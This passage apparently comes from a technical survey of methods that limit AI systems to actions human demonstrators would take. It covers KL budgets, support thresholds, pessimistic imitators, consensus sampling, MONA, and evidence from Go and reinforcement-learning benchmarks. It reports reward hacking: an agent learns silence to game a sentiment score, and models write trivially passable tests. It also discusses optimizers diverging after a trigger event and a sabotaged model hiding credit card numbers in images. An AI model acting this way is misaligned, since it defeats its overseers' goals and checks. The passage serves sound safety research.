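In a situation no demonstrator has faced, a careful imitator has little evidence about what people would do, so it has to give some probability to acts they would never take. It gives the most to simple acts, because a good predictor favours simple explanations. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward also tend to be simple, since "do whatever raises the score" is a short instruction. An optimizer can then gain a lot of reward by doing something the humans never would, while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator small.

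Cohen and colleagues make this exact with Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that considers every program that could have produced the data. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and programs that predict badly lose weight to those that predict well. The complexity K of something is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

Theorem 1 concerns an event E that has never happened before. Once it happens, some policy scores as close to the maximum as one likes, while its KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of the system's life is less than:

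$$K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi)+d\quad\text{bits}$$

U is the objective, v is the score the policy must beat, and ξ is the probability the predictor assigned to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for a search procedure. If the objective just adds up rewards, K(U) is very small. K(vξ) is harder to interpret, but a convenient choice of v can reduce it.

The proof takes each program that might describe the humans and adds an instruction to behave the same way until E happens and then maximize the score. If the instruction takes 30 bits, the altered program starts with about a billionth of the original's weight. Data from before E can't reduce that share, because the two programs make identical predictions until then. When E happens, the altered programs together have at least that share of the total weight, so the penalty for switching to maximizing the score is at most 30 bits, or 21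 nats. The penalty applies only once, however long the system then runs.

More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet occurred. According to Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The event can be as plain as the arrival of a particular time step, such as step one trillion, which is far off but has the short description "10 to the power 12". Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. A system could imitate people with no KL divergence until such an event, then diverge as much as its KL limit allows.

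### What the idealized setting leaves open

No computer can run Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs, but the theorem doesn't cover neural networks. The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy exists near the imitator, but a real training run might not find it. Cohen and colleagues also assume that such a policy would be harmful, and they support this assumption with earlier work on reward maximization.

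A budget of 20 nats is about 29 bits, while a search procedure written in an ordinary programming language takes thousands. The theorem therefore doesn't show that 20 nats is enough for a system to start maximizing its score. A model trained on human text may need far fewer bits, because it has already learned concepts such as flattery and theft, but nobody has measured how many.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

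Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. They trained a system to play the teacher in a written conversation, while the original Mixtral wrote the student's lines. A separate program rated each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the teacher's reward was the sum of these ratings. The original Mixtral also served as the imitator. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

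A fixed KL penalty per token was hard to tune because agents either ignored it once they had found a rewarding strategy or never made progress. The researchers therefore built a network that keeps its total KL divergence within a budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, then discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

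With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing, and the rating program scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. Silent exchanges are short, so more of them fit into a conversation. For example, if an ordinary exchange took 40 tokens and a silent one took 10, a conversation could hold 6 ordinary replies, worth at most 6 points, or 25 silent ones, worth 12.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the change in spacing or for guaranteed silence, but the agents used almost all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

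Most of the cost came in the first few replies. After several silent turns the imitator predicts more silence, so continuing costs almost nothing.

If an agent always produces conversations of a certain kind and differs from the imitator by 10 nats, the imitator must give that kind a total probability of at least e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agents were probably further from the human data than from the imitator. They did not count such conversations, however, and web text may contain many worksheets and damaged pages where a speaker's name is followed by a blank. Records of teachers at work would be a fairer comparison than web text.

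The researchers also had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, compare pairs of conversations:

| Comparison | First teacher judged better | First teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20-nat agent against the imitator | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the imitator | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The agents with more freedom to depart from the imitator taught worse and more simply. The margins of error are 2 to 5 percentage points, so this order is clear.

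Doubling the conversation to 512 tokens, with the same total budget, halves the average KL divergence available per token. This did not bring the agents closer to the imitator, since silent replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The reason is that switching to silence uses up KL budget only once, and in a longer conversation the agent has more time to benefit from it. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total KL divergence instead of the average per token.

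The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can easily steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It doesn't test whether high-scoring policies tend to be simple, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its score.

### Would a threshold have stopped it?

Cohen and colleagues did not try a support limit, but the pattern of the agent's divergence from the imitator suggests that a threshold on token probability could have failed. If the agent used all 20 nats to make one token certain, that token would have a probability of about 2 in a billion under the imitator, and any sensible threshold would block it. If it used 2 nats on each of ten tokens, each would have a probability of about 0.14 and pass easily. A threshold would have prevented the silence only if it blocked at least one token the agent needed.

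A threshold also doesn't limit the total improbability of a sequence of actions. With ε at 0.01, an agent may choose 25 tokens that each have a probability of 0.02. Their negative log-probabilities sum to 98 nats, far more than either budget allowed. The agent also needs to force the silence only until the imitator begins to predict it, after which silence passes any threshold.

Grouping whole conversations by kind and setting a threshold on each group's probability would probably have worked. Cohen and colleagues consider simple behaviours like silence fairly unlikely when the imitator writes by itself, so mostly silent conversations should fall below a threshold of 1 per cent. But the designer would need to group silent teachers separately from talkative ones before any agent had tried silence.

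### Taking the lowest plausible probability

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose using a different imitator, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps many models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the human to choose.

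Suppose three models are equally credible:

| | Action x | Action y | Action z | Chance of asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Model 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Averaging the models gives z a probability of about 0.03. A support limit with ε at 0.01 then permits z, and the system takes it every time if it has the highest proxy score. Taking the minimum instead gives z a probability of zero, so the system can choose only x or y. A single plausible model that excludes z would have been enough to rule it out. If the human ever picks z when asked, models 1 and 3 drop out, and z becomes available.

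A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. Three models with equal weights all count if α is at most 1/3. With weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, an α of 0.05 excludes the third model. A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious, because more models count as plausible and any one of them can block an action.

The guarantees require the list to include a correct model of the demonstrator, with initial weight w. With probability at least 1 − α/w, that model remains plausible forever. While it does, the minimum for an action never exceeds the demonstrator's true probability of taking it. A support limit based on the minimum therefore permits only actions in the demonstrator's threshold support. Likewise, a policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is within the same budget of the demonstrator. The altered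 programs in the proof of Theorem 1 no longer help the optimizer, because they cannot raise the minimum above the correct model's probability.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that an event that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, even if mistakes are permanent and the system cannot restart. The proof assumes that the surroundings and the demonstrator respond to actions in the same way whoever takes them. However, the upper bound on the event's probability under the imitator falls much more slowly than its probability under the demonstrator. For very rare events, squaring the demonstrator's probability, say from one in a trillion to one in a trillion trillion, makes the bound only about eight times smaller.

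### How often the imitator asks

Let θ_t be the chance of asking at step t and |A| the number of available actions. The expected sum of the cubes of these chances is bounded:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\theta_t^{\,3}\ \le\ \frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

Because the sum of the cubed chances of asking is finite, the imitator's questions must become rare, but they may never stop. For example, if the chance of asking at step t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, yet the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

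The bound is too large to help with planning staffing. If w is one in a million and the designer accepts a 1 per cent risk of losing the correct model, α has to be 10⁻⁸. With three actions, the bound is then about 7 × 10³¹, so a system could ask a question at every step for its entire life without exceeding it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge this weakness and don't know whether a better bound is possible.

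In their small simulation, the imitator did much better than that. It learned to copy a travel agent who chooses restaurant features, such as a Michelin star, for three fussy clients, who left if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. There were about half a million candidate models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. Only three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it asked in about 4 per cent of those steps. The simulation's candidates were certain to include the true model, which a real designer can't guarantee.

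These results are for a system that only imitates. An optimizer could ask a human more often, because pursuing high scores may lead it into situations where the models disagree. Cohen and colleagues note that scoring every interrupted task as zero would encourage the optimizer to act for itself whenever its limit allows. They add that it would ideally ask a human whenever it doesn't act.

### Ensembles and other approximations

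In 2024, nobody knew how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. The definition requires an up-to-date weight for every program that might describe the demonstrator. A version restricted to fast programs is computable but still far too slow to use. Ordinary training produces a single network that predicts well on average, but no list of the other models that fit the data.

An ensemble of separately trained networks is the obvious substitute. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe a 2019 system by Menda and colleagues that hands control to the demonstrator when its networks' outputs differ enough. These handovers made the imitator more robust in experiments, but the environments used were ones that restart after a failure.

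An ensemble protects against an error only if at least one member avoids it. Suppose each of five networks has a 10 per cent chance of assigning too high a probability to a dangerous action. All five make the mistake one time in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but may make it almost one time in ten if the errors come from the same gap in the training data. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on ensembles where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the members cover every relevant possibility.

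Even small disagreements between models can make an imitator ask for help often when it writes text. If the models' minimum probabilities add up to 0.99 at each token, an imitator that writes token by token has only a 13 per cent chance of finishing a 200-token reply without asking. The designer could have it ask about whole drafts instead, but the models would then have to group drafts by meaning in the same way.

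*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines when an agent can avoid catastrophe by asking a human mentor for help. The agent tries to maximize the chance of getting through every decision without a catastrophe. The paper proves that, in general, an agent must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn in a setting where mistakes are harmless, both the agent's rate of asking and its shortfall compared with the mentor can approach zero.

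A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), has the agent act alone when the current state is close to ones it has already asked about, and ask for help otherwise. This doesn't require a complete list of models, but like a neighbourhood constraint, it does require a measure of distance that reflects danger. For example, two patients with similar charts should count as far apart if only one of them is allergic to the drug.

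### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine several existing models when some may be unsafe or even sabotaged and nobody knows which. The designer assumes that at least s of the k models are safe and chooses a number of rounds, R. In each round, the algorithm draws a candidate y from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability:

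$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities that the models give } y}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}$$

If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it gives no answer.

When s is 2, the method applied to the three models of x, y and z accepts x about 93 per cent of the time, y about 94 per cent, and z never. It fails to answer 10 per cent of the time with one round and 1 per cent with two. When s is 1, it uses the minimum, and a single round fails 20 per cent of the time, the same as the chance of asking in the table.

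Whatever outputs count as harmful, the algorithm's probability of producing one is at most R times the average probability under the s safest models. The designer doesn't have to define harm or recognize it, which matters because some dangers, such as a secret message hidden in an image, can be impossible to detect by inspection.

The algorithm samples rather than searching for high scores, so it isn't itself a support limit. A designer could adapt it by training imitators on different demonstrators' records and permitting an action only if the average of the s lowest probabilities the imitators assign to it exceeds ε. With s above 1, this is less cautious than using only the lowest probability, but one bad imitator can't block every action.

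Consensus sampling works only if the safe models often give similar probabilities to the same outputs. Kalai and colleagues give an example with three models, where two are safe and overlap by 0.2. The chance of no answer after R rounds is then at most 0.9^R. Guaranteeing a 99 per cent chance of an answer would take 44 rounds, and the bound on harm would rise to 44 times the safe models' average. For long texts the overlap may be exponentially small, even between harmless models. The method therefore suits yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas better than essays.

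In a test with 30 image prompts, two sources drew ordinary images and a third hid a fictitious credit card number in each of its images. Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and with four rounds it always gave an answer. But the two ordinary sources were the same image model sampled twice, so they overlapped perfectly. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether independently trained models would agree often enough.

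*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that keeps the rejected candidates. If every round fails, it tosses a coin and either gives no answer or returns one of the better candidates. This reduces refusals, but a designer who wants a firm limit on novel actions would do better to send the case to a person.

### Human approval instead of precedent

All of these methods treat a lack of human precedent as a reason to stop or ask. Critics reply that people can often judge a result well even when they wouldn't have taken the steps that led to it. Someone might reasonably reward a system for winning at chess or curing malaria, even if it took some steps no person would take.

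A designer can therefore ask whether a person expects a novel action to turn out well. Suppose the shop's system proposes to post the customer a new base for the faulty kettle, which no clerk has ever done. A support limit would rule this out, but a manager may see immediately that it is cheap and honest. The manager might also reject some abuses common enough among clerks to pass a threshold.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow, so a system can learn a long plan that nobody understands. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The overseer must not base this estimate on what happened afterwards. In experiments where the estimate depended on outcomes, systems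 could again learn to cheat over several steps.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model write tests for a programming task and then write code to pass them. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. Training with MONA led to a lower measured reward, but the resulting code did much better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers ran each method ten times.

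MONA provably removes the system's incentive to influence later states and rewards. This helps against harmful plans made of ordinary steps, because an early step is no longer rewarded for making a later abuse possible. But the system still has an incentive to win approval for the current step, including by misleading the overseer. So MONA doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as telling users what they already believe. It also removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning, so a system might still cheat for reasons it picked up elsewhere in training.

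Requiring approval can also make a system less capable. Farquhar and colleagues point to move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to approve it in advance would probably have refused. They considered the risks from the systems of early 2025 too limited to justify this loss of capability, and recommended studying MONA for much more capable systems.

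Retries weaken human approval just as they weaken an automatic check, so the designer should limit the number of proposals per case and treat repeated rejections as a warning.

People can also judge actions before a system takes any. In *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, Leike and Reddy (2019) had people evaluate hypothetical behaviour so that an agent could learn about unsafe states without entering them. Their examples include driving a robot into a ditch and sending an embarrassing email to one's boss. A designer can use the same approach to collect opinions on novel actions while there is still time to think about them.

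### Widening the permitted set

The simplest way to combine precedent with approval is to let the system act freely inside the permitted set and send everything else to a person. If 1 per cent of 40,000 daily cases went to a manager and each took two minutes, reviews would take about 13 hours a day. The shop would need to add reviewers or turn some approvals into standing permissions.

A standing permission should describe the situation as well as the action. A manager who approves posting a new kettle base has not approved posting replacement parts for gas heaters. The permission should also start with a small quota, because the manager may be wrong about the consequences. By the same arithmetic as for unseen actions, the shop needs about 300 uses without harm to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of uses cause harm. Those uses must be varied, and the shop must wait long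 enough for any harm to appear.

Another option is to gather more human examples where the estimate is weakest. When the imitator asks for help, the demonstrator's answer adds a record in the kind of situation where records were missing. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) takes a related approach to exploration, training one policy to do the task cautiously and another to collect data in unfamiliar states from which the first is predicted to be able to return to expert behaviour. This suits a robot that can step back from an unfamiliar position better than it suits a surgeon's assistant, because a wrong prediction about whether the system can recover may cause permanent harm.

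The system's own actions must stay out of the demonstrators' records. If the largest dose any doctor has given is 500 ml, a neighbourhood constraint of 50 ml lets the system give 550 ml. If the hospital logs that dose as a demonstration, the limit rises to 600 ml, and after nine such rounds it reaches 1,000 ml, although no doctor ever gave more than 500 ml. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda avoid this by recording who chose each action and updating their models only on the demonstrator's choices. A hospital could do the same, and keep a separate list of approved novel doses so that it can withdraw any that turn out badly.

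## Measuring the capability given up

Limiting an AI to actions a human demonstrator would take blocks good novel actions along with bad ones, and human approval recovers only the good ones that someone has time to review. Before accepting that loss, a designer should measure how much better the system would do without the limit, how much it can improve on the demonstrators within the limit, and how much searching it needs to find the best permitted action.

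### The gap, the gain and the cost of searching

Let v(a) be the true value of action a in a given situation. The gap is the difference between the best action of all and the best permitted one. The gain is the difference between the best permitted action and the demonstrators' average:

$$\text{gap}=\max_{a} v(a)-\max_{a:\,\beta(a|s)>\varepsilon} v(a)\qquad\quad \text{gain}=\max_{a:\,\beta(a|s)>\varepsilon} v(a)-\sum_a \beta(a|s)\,v(a)$$

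A system that searches by sampling from the imitator may never come across the best permitted action. By the rule for unseen actions, it needs about 3/p samples for a 95 per cent chance of drawing an action of probability p at least once. That is about 60 samples for the cash refund and about 3 million for an action with a probability of one in a million. If each sample is a page of text that costs a tenth of a penny to generate, the second search costs £3,000. A system that can list the possible actions, or has learned to propose good ones, avoids most of this cost and uses the imitator only to check its choice.

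With ε at 0.01, the gap at the returns desk is 0.6 stars (5.0 minus 4.4) and the gain is about 1.0 star (4.4 minus 3.4). But the gap in proxy score overstates the capability given up, because the shop loses nothing it wants when the limit stops the system from buying ratings. The shop does lose something when the limit blocks mailing a new base for the kettle, which no clerk has ever done but a manager would approve. People therefore have to judge the actions that an unrestricted system takes and the limit would block.

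### Evidence from Go

Go is the best-known game in which a machine beat people with moves people rarely play. According to Google's *AlphaGo*, the program's developers trained a network on 30 million moves by human experts until it predicted the expert's move 57 per cent of the time. The program then improved by playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol four games to one.

Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol. It gave the same estimate for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win. Positions that far into a game have almost certainly never occurred before, so both estimates must be generalized from other positions.

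Google DeepMind (2026) describes move 37 as showing that AI can go beyond mimicking human experts. An imitator would almost never play it. But a strict support limit would have permitted it, while a threshold of 0.001 would have excluded both move 37 and the human move that beat AlphaGo. Part of the gap in Go therefore consists of rare, brilliant human moves, which a lower threshold would recover. Such moves also take little computation to find, because a Go board has only 361 points and a program can consider every legal move. Sampling from an imitator would take about 30,000 draws to find one with the same reliability.

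AlphaGo Zero, a later program, learned from self-play alone, starting from random moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, compared it with earlier versions using Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead means a 75 per cent chance of winning:

| Program | Learned from human games | Elo rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
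| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had played Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. Better network design explains most of the 1,446-point Elo gap between them. Silver and colleagues found that one design change was worth over 600 points and another about 600. Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same algorithm and architecture as Zero, but also used human games and some hand-designed inputs. Zero was rated 327 points higher than Master and won their match 89–11.

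The comparison with Master measures the effect of starting from human knowledge. It doesn't measure the capability lost by restricting a system to moves that people play, because Master had no such restriction. Master still beat top professionals 60–0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network with Zero's architecture purely to predict human moves. Zero overtook this imitator within 24 hours, although the imitator was better at predicting what people would play. Zero could both choose better among human moves and play moves outside the human repertoire, and the restriction would remove only the second advantage. Zero later preferred some corner sequences that professionals had not known.

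A cleaner experiment would take a strong program, forbid every move to which a human imitator assigns a probability below some threshold, and play it against the unrestricted version. If the restricted program won 36 per cent of the games, the gap would be about 100 Elo points. Repeating the match at several thresholds would show how much of the gap comes from moves that people rarely play and how much from moves they essentially never play.

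### Outplaying the demonstrators

A system can sometimes beat its demonstrators by choosing their most common action. Suppose that in every position of a game, players find the best move 60 per cent of the time. An imitator makes mistakes as often as they do. A system that always takes the imitator's most probable move plays perfectly, even though a player has only about a one in 750 million chance of finding 40 best moves in a row. *Transcendence*, a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, reported a similar effect in a chess model that outplayed the weaker players whose games it was trained on.

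The method works only when mistakes differ from player to player. If 60 per cent of players make the same mistake, that mistake is the most probable move, and a system needs some way to evaluate moves to avoid it. Searching ahead to evaluate moves raised AlphaGo Zero's rating from 3,055, when its network played its most probable move, to 5,185. That network was trained on self-play, so the figures only suggest what search could add to a human imitator. Cicero, which scored about twice its opponents' average in league play, is a closer example of a system choosing well from a list of mostly human-like moves.

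A designer should measure the gain separately for each unit of action, because this perfect game passes any sensible threshold on single moves but fails a threshold of one in a million on whole games.

### When the imitator cannot do what people can

The gap and the gain are calculated as if the designer knows β. An imitator may be much worse at a task than its demonstrators, in which case a limit based on it excludes things the demonstrators do easily. In the Sudoku case from *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, the gap is negligible if the demonstrators solve most puzzles. But if their imitator produces the correct grid once in a million attempts, a limit of ε = 0.01 on whole grids blocks every solution.

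Lowering the threshold to one in ten million would permit the correct grid, along with a great many wrong ones. Applying the threshold to each digit instead of the whole grid may work better. Suppose the puzzle has 50 empty cells and the imitator gives the correct digit in each a probability of 0.76. It then completes a correct grid about once in 900,000 attempts, but every correct digit passes a threshold of 0.01. A system that can solve the puzzle by its own method could therefore write the solution digit by digit without breaking the limit. The limit would not make the system's reasoning human, and it would block the correct solution if the imitator were confidently wrong about even one cell.

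Learning on the job is harder to imitate. Byrnes, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, considers a language model trained to copy a game-playing program as that program improves over a million steps. After training, the model's weights stay fixed. It may reproduce the play it observed, but to keep improving as the program would, it would have to simulate a million further weight changes without changing its own weights. An ideal predictor that considered every possible program could do this, because it would find the learning program. Byrnes argues that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, cannot. In his view, a language model can imitate a person before or after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but it cannot imitate how the person learns.

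Commenters on the post objected that a model can write notes to itself and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write useful ones. One pointed to work from February 2026 that quickly turns documents into changes to a model's weights. Byrnes replied that notes do little to help a reader who lacks the concepts in them. He predicts that a model trained on text with all linear algebra removed could not extend the subject even when given a textbook, though nobody has run that experiment. If software changes the weights as the model works, he attributes the learning to that software, not to imitation.

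This disagreement matters for a support limit mainly on long projects. After six weeks of failed reactions, a chemist may try something that would have seemed pointless on the first day. An imitator that hasn't learned from the failures may give that experiment almost no probability, so the limit excludes an action the chemist would take. A designer can check for this by comparing the probabilities the imitator gives to people's actions in the first and sixth weeks of past projects. If the probabilities are much lower in the sixth week, the limit becomes stricter as the project goes on, and the designer should retrain the imitator on records from later stages.

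### What pass@k measures

Language models offer much more data on rare successes. Researchers give a model the same problem k times and count it as solved if at least one answer is correct. Pass@k is the share of problems solved in this way. With n recorded attempts, c of them correct, the usual estimate for one problem is:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. With one correct answer in four attempts, the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5.

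Pass@k relies on someone being able to recognize a correct answer. Best-of-N returns only the answer with the highest proxy score, so it can fail on a problem that counts as solved under pass@k.

A rise in pass@1 can hide a fall in pass@k at large k. Suppose a model solves problem X on 10 per cent of attempts and problem Y on 1 per cent. After training, it solves X on 90 per cent of attempts and never solves Y. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 5.5 to 45 per cent, while pass@500 falls from almost 100 to 50 per cent.

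For a support limit, k corresponds roughly to a probability threshold of 1/k. An imitator usually solves a problem within 100 attempts if its chance of success on each attempt is well above 0.01, and usually fails if the chance is well below that. Its pass@100 therefore approximates the share of problems that would remain solvable under a threshold of 0.01, provided the threshold applies to the combined probability of all correct answers and not to each wording separately.

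### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Developers train many current reasoning models through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each final answer or runs the code. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve beforehand with enough attempts.

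*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

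A model can reach a correct final answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They conclude that the training mostly helps a model find solutions the base model can already produce, and that learning from a stronger model's answers can add new ones.

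Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tracked individual questions. They compared the base model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with ProRL-1.5B-v2, a version that had undergone unusually long reinforcement learning. With up to 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the benchmark, the results were:

| Which model solved the question | Questions |
| --- | --- |
| Both | 2,388 |
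| Only the trained model | 48 |
| Only the base model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

Some of the changes are due to chance. If a model's success probability on a question is 1/n, it has a 63 per cent chance of solving it within n attempts, so two runs of n attempts by the same model would give different results on nearly half of such questions. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, and 48 gains against 175 losses is far too uneven to be chance alone. The trained model may still be able to solve the questions counted as losses, because failing all 8,192 attempts means only that its success probability is probably below about 0.0004.

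The same study shows how much the number of attempts can affect a comparison:

| Task and model | One attempt | Many attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard graph colouring, base model | 12% | 100% (2,048 attempts) |
| Hard graph colouring, trained model | 96% | 100% (2,048 attempts) |
| Leg counting, base model | 4% | 40% (1,024 attempts) |
| Leg counting, trained model | 28% | 30% (1,024 attempts) |
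| Minerva, trained by imitation | 36% | 67% (256 attempts) |
| Minerva, trained by reinforcement | 41% | 55% (256 attempts) |

On graph colouring, reinforcement learning removed nearly all the search needed to solve problems, without changing which ones the model could solve. The two Minerva models started from the same base model, which solved 63 per cent of the questions in 256 attempts. One was then trained on worked solutions, which raised that figure, and the other was trained with reinforcement learning, which lowered it.

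These results suggest that a loose limit around the base model would have removed little capability on these tasks, since the 48 questions that only the trained model solved make up 2 per cent of its successes. A stricter limit, such as a threshold of 0.01, would have removed more, because the base model solves many questions only once in 1,000 attempts.

However, the answers a base model can reach are not the same as those a human demonstrator would give. Yue and colleagues' base models for mathematics learned mostly from text of all kinds, and the one behind ProRL learned from the answers of DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning. Neither study imposed a limit that ruled out answers the base model would not give. ProRL's training used a KL penalty but periodically reset the reference model, so the penalty did not hold the model near its starting point. The studies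 measure how far ordinary training moved these models, so they don't show a designer how much capability a model would lose if it were limited to what mathematicians or programmers would do.

### Where training extends a model's reach

ProRL's developers argue that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens existing abilities in subjects where the base model is already strong, but can substantially extend them in other subjects. Four of them co-wrote *The Invisible Leash?*, which also reports some extension of abilities. The later ProRL model gained 48 questions, 39 of them outside mathematics. An earlier version stayed ahead of the base model on three kinds of puzzle at every number of attempts Wu, Xuan and colleagues allowed.

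Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, found a clearer case in mazes. They took a model that reads images and trained it on mazes of up to five steps and two turns. The base model solved essentially no mazes of five or more steps, even with 512 attempts at each maze. The trained model solved some mazes of six and seven steps, longer than any in its training, but none of eight or more.

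In the mazes, the effect of a limit depends heavily on whether it applies to whole routes or single moves. Each step is up, down, left or right, so there are 1,024 possible five-step routes. Choosing five moves at random would find the right route in about 39 per cent of mazes within 512 attempts. The base model did worse than this, although every move in a correct route is ordinary. A limit on whole routes based on that model would forbid nearly all the trained model's successes, while a limit on single moves might permit them.

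The reward also helped. Shen and colleagues gave partial credit for each correct move at the start of a route, so the model could learn a long route without first finding the whole of it by chance. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse what happens when the reward depends only on the final answer. They assume that a model already has the necessary skills and must learn which to use at each step. Training makes a skill more likely at a given step if this ratio is above 1:

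$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{the model uses the skill at that step})}{P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{it uses another})}$$

Suppose the right first step leads to a correct answer only 1 per cent of the time, because the model usually makes a mistake later, while a crude guess succeeds 2 per cent of the time. The ratio of these success rates is 0.5, so training discourages the right first step. If the model were better at the later steps, so that the right first step succeeded 10 per cent of the time, the ratio would be 5 and training would reinforce it. A weak base model can therefore prevent training from finding a new combination of skills even when no rule forbids it, so a designer who removed a support limit might see little improvement.

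### Where the lost solutions go

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) investigates why trained models stop finding some solutions. The researchers used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, both 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 make 24. A computer can list every solution, so the researchers could measure what share of them a model found in 320 attempts.

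In one training run, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 5.1 per cent at step 50 to 28.5 per cent at step 275, while the share of solutions found fell from 33.7 to 11.1 per cent. Most of the change occurred before the first calculation. Training made the model much less likely to start solutions with certain openings, such as "4 ×", but better at finishing them. When Zhou and Li supplied one of these openings, the trained model completed a solution with it 21.2 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent when the opening was not supplied. The model at step 50 completed 11.3 per cent when given such an opening.

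The measured loss also depends on the baseline. The untrained model found only 9.7 per cent of the solutions, largely because it seldom wrote answers in the required format. The final model had slightly broader coverage, and its pass@256 was 38.5 per cent, compared with 22.8 for the untrained model, but it had lost a great deal since step 50. A designer who compares only the first and last versions of a system could miss such a loss.

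An AI trained under a support limit could lose permitted options in the same way. The shop's system might stop offering exchanges because store credit usually scores well, even when an exchange would be better. Loosening the limit would not bring exchanges back, so the designer could instead have the system consider each common opening, or draw some drafts from an earlier version. Zhou and Li recovered some variety by blending part of the final network with the network from step 50, which raised the share of solutions found by 37 per cent without lowering single-attempt accuracy.

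### New mathematics and human support

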